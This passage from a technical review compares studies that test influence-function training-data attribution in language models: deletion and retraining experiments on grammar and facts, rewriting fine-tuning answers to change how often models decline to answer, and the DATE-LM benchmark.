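Retraining a language model on many random subsets takes so much computation that recent studies test more specific predictions. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on all the training data and another on the same data minus any text with a known property. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked whether attribution traced those cases to the removed text.

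The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts. One pattern was reflexive pronouns, where a model should prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version, and also by that influence minus their influence on the incorrect version. The subtraction removes influence from features the two versions share, such as the word "boy".

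The GPT-2-style models were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers compared K-FAC with TrackStar and gradient similarity but did not include TRAK. All three methods used compressed gradients, so the test compares ways of estimating curvature rather than full gradients with projected ones. On average, the highest-ranked text was relevant, but how much of it contained the property itself depended on the property, the size of the model and the attribution method.

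The facts were harder to test. Only 601 of the benchmark's 7,731 facts had two entities that appeared together more than ten times in the largest training set. The model trained on that set answered 3.6% of the questions correctly, so the researchers trained another model on Wikipedia.

This design counts a sentence without the property as a miss, even if the sentence helped the model learn the property. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined such sentences in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by their influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they retrained without the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5% of the data, using the same initial weights and data order as before.

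For every pattern and every model, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy fell less after removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test sentences. It also fell less after removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern, in the five cases with enough of them to try, although many such sentences remained in the training data.

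The effect was also fairly specific. Removing the sentences influential for a pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the removed sentences were those influential for another pattern. However, many of the largest losses were on patterns the original models had not learned well, including one on which they chose the correct sentence only 31% of the time.

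The experiment removed three groups for every pattern and a fourth for five of them, which required about 250 retrained models. The results are strong evidence that EK-FAC can find large groups of sentences that matter, but not that it ranks any single sentence correctly. They also suggest that the relevant but indirect examples in Sindlinger and colleagues' results were not necessarily errors. TRAK's earlier fact-tracing test had a similar outcome: removing TRAK's selections did more harm than removing all the passages marked as stating the facts. Dai and colleagues did not run TRAK, so their experiment does not show whether it would have chosen better or worse sentences than EK-FAC.

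### Why deleting influential examples sometimes does little

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained much weaker results from deletion in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They studied whether language models decline to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used EK-FAC and 300 example queries to rank the fine-tuning data of four models with one to seven billion parameters. They then deleted the 2.5% of examples ranked most helpful or most harmful, or doubled their weight, and fine-tuned the models again with the data in the same order.

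Neither change worked reliably. The models were often about as likely to decline as the unmodified model, and sometimes their tendency to decline changed in the opposite direction to the prediction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern. But when the researchers kept the questions from the same examples and rewrote the answers, the effect was strong. The models declined more often after training on answers rewritten to decline, and less often after training on answers rewritten to attempt a response. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a much smaller effect.

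Rewriting an example's answer does not test the influence function's prediction about deleting the example, because the new answer produces a different gradient. The model may learn what a deleted example contained from other examples or from pretraining, while a new answer can train it on something that contradicts the rest of the data. The ranking may therefore identify questions whose answers are useful to rewrite without correctly predicting the effect of deleting an example.

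Both this study and Dai and colleagues' changed about 2.5% of the training data using EK-FAC, so the difference in results needs another explanation. There are several candidates:

- **Pretraining.** Dai and colleagues trained from scratch, so the removed sentences were part of everything the model ever saw. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already learned from far more data.
- **The quantity attributed.** The grammar study compared a correct sentence with an almost identical incorrect one. The study of declining used the average log-probability of the desired answers, which can also rise when a model learns their general style.
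- **Normalization.** Dai and colleagues divided each score by a measure of the sentence's gradient size. Luo and colleagues' formula doesn't do this.
- **The outcome measured.** A small change in log-probability can reverse a preference between two similar sentences but may not change whether a model declines to answer.

Running both kinds of test on the same model would help to separate these explanations.

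*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, compares how useful methods are for selecting training data, filtering out toxic examples and finding the source of a fact. No method was best at all three tasks, simple baselines were sometimes a reasonable alternative to gradient-based methods, and the results depended on details of how each task was set up. A method's LDS is therefore a poor guide to how well it will filter data or find a source, unless someone has also tested the method on that task.
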